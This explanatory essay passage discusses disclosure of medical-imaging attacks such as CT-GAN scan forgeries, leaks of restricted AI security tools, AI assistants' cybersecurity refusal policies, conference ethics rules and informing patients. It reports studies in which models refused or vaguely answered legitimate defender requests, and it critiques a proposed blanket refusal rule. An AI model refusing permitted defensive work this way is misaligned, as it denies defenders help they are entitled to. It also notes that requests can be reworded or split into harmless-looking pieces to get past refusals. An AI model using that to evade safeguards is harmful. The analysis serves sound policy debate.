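Finding flaws faster doesn't help much with this, because the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching them, according to Anthropic. A US government agency is paying the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers $6.9 million to develop AI tools that improve security updates for hospital equipment with less disruption to care, according to AuntMinnie's *Siemens wins $6.9M ARPA-H contract for medical device cybersecurity*. The contract covers only the first phase of the project, so it may not produce much before attackers have models like Mythos.

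The time restriction buys also depends on nobody leaking the material. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a chance $p$ of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the attack details, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39 percent. With 200 recipients, it is about 87 percent. A group that wants to include small hospitals therefore has to accept a high risk of a leak or share only material that would do little harm if it got out.

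Tools meant for defenders can leak or be misused. Health-ISAC compares Mythos with Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate attackers and that criminals have also adopted. Digital Health Insights cites a report that an unauthorised group claimed to have accessed Mythos, apparently without malicious intent.

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can close an intruder's account and review what they did. Researchers who share a file of trained weights can do neither once someone has copied it. This is a good reason to run a forgery network for other laboratories instead of sending it to them.

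Defenders can also lose access to a hosted model. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, a later version of the model, over national security risks. About two weeks later it let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use it again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). A hospital that relied on such a model for its security could lose access overnight through no fault of its own, and one outside the United States might wait longer to get it back.

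### Who loses when details stay private

Vetting tends to favour large, well-known organisations. Solaiyappan was at a high school when he tested detectors on CT-GAN's scans, and a committee vetting defence researchers might well have turned him down. It might also reject a small hospital that couldn't show it would store the material safely, though such hospitals may be among those that most need help.

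Restricting attack details also makes mistakes harder to catch. Readers can tell that Ghosh and colleagues overstated their improvement against GPT-5 only because the paper includes the table of scores. If only selected developers had received the table, hospitals might have heard just the exaggerated claim. A company that sells a detector has an even stronger motive to exaggerate an attack that its customers can't examine.

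Private reports can leave manufacturers with too little reason to act, as Yaben and colleagues found when they reported exposed imaging servers. A researcher can press a manufacturer to act, without publishing working code, by announcing in advance when she will name the product and describe the danger.

Combining a deadline with restricted code deals fairly well with the complaint that manufacturers do nothing, but it still leaves claims that nobody can check. To address that, the researcher could let an independent laboratory repeat the attack and publish its results, which would at least give buyers a second opinion.

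### Requests to AI assistants

AI assistants face the same problem when someone says they protect a hospital's imaging network and asks how an attacker could get into it. The assistant can't check the person's ID or call the hospital. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that AI agents cannot reliably verify whether a user has permission to test a system. They propose that agents always refuse to carry out offensive tests on healthcare, government, power grid and transport systems, because a mistake could cause catastrophic harm.

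This rule would stop some careless or malicious users, but it would also stop testers hired by the hospital. NIST and many security specialists recommend this testing, and a small hospital may not be able to pay for fully manual tests. Criminals could switch to a model without the rule. The rule makes more sense for an agent that acts on live equipment, where an error could interrupt treatment, than for an assistant that explains a warning or helps a hospital configure encryption.

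Language models already hinder defenders by refusing legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2 percent of cases, ranging from 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3 to 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests to help make a system harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software.

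| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| No attack-related words, such as "exploit" | 11.2% |
| Attack-related words | 30.5% |
| No statement that the user had permission | 11.6% |
| Statement that the user had permission | 21.8% |
| Attack-related words and a statement of permission | 50.0% |

Users who said they had permission got more refusals than those who didn't say so. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them. When the researchers reworded requests to remove the statement, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. But they describe rewording requests that a model had already refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without the rewording.

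The 50 percent figure is especially uncertain. The published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both attack-related words and a statement of permission, and that the models refused about five of them. The models date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Still, with 291 refusals, the study is good evidence that models were refusing to give defenders help they should have had.

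Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging requests by what users ask for and ignoring what they say about themselves. An assistant's developer would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

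On this basis, an assistant should readily explain how to check whether a hospital's archive accepts unencrypted connections. Hospital staff need to know this, and the explanation gives an attacker very little of what an attack requires. The assistant should refuse to write a program that replaces scans in a working archive, because few defenders would need such a program and it would carry out most of an attack. A user's claim to work for the hospital wouldn't change either answer.

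Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around judgments based on content by dividing a forbidden task into small, harmless-looking requests. The developer therefore also has to watch for patterns across requests. Some legitimate work, such as testing a detector against new forgeries, would look dangerous however well the assistant judged the content. Programmes such as Daybreak can help with these cases because the company verifies the organisation beforehand, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether to believe a claim made in the conversation.

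### What conferences ask of researchers

Researchers often make these decisions shortly before they submit a paper, so conferences can influence them. USENIX Security, where Mirsky and colleagues presented CT-GAN, required authors submitting to its 2025 meeting to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expected them to share their code and data or explain why they couldn't. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

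The USENIX sharing rule makes results easier to check, but it also requires a group to justify withholding a forgery tool. A group that releases one has to justify the release only in its ethics discussion, which may be as thin as the ethics statement in the MedFocusLeak paper. Reviewers could ask whom the authors warned, how long they waited, and what defenders could do with the code that they couldn't do with altered scans alone.

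### Telling patients

Patients can't patch a hospital's image archive (PACS), but they have an interest in knowing about the risk. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors should sometimes tell patients that an attacker could mislead the AI used in their care. Patients can give valid consent to a procedure only if they know the important risks, and a risk's importance depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. An altered image could lead to the wrong operation. Kiener adds that a victim of an attack is wronged as well as injured, and that people reasonably take this more seriously than an accident.

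Several US courts have held that doctors have to disclose only risks inherent in the procedure itself. Kiener argues that adversarial examples are an inherent risk of using the AI because they exploit the way it normally works, and there is no separate fault that someone could repair. This is his answer to the objection that the risk is one of crime rather than medicine, and that doctors aren't experts on criminals. He also points out that if a patient can choose between treatment with and without AI, the doctor has to explain the drawbacks of both for the patient to have a real choice.

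His argument is stronger on the harm of an attack than on its likelihood. His evidence for the likelihood is the growth in cyberattacks on hospitals in general, but there is still no publicly confirmed attack of this kind on a clinical AI system. The risk is also somewhat separable from the AI, because an attacker has to change the image first, and a hospital can make that harder. Choosing a human reader wouldn't necessarily protect a patient, since CT-GAN's forgeries deceived radiologists too.

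For a routine chest X-ray, a separate warning about adversarial examples would probably worry patients without helping them decide anything. Telling them makes more sense when an operation depends heavily on an AI system's report and the hospital offers an alternative, or when the patient has particular reason to fear an attack. The doctor could then explain that software can be misled and offer a second scan or an independent reading, without giving the attack code to the patient or the public.
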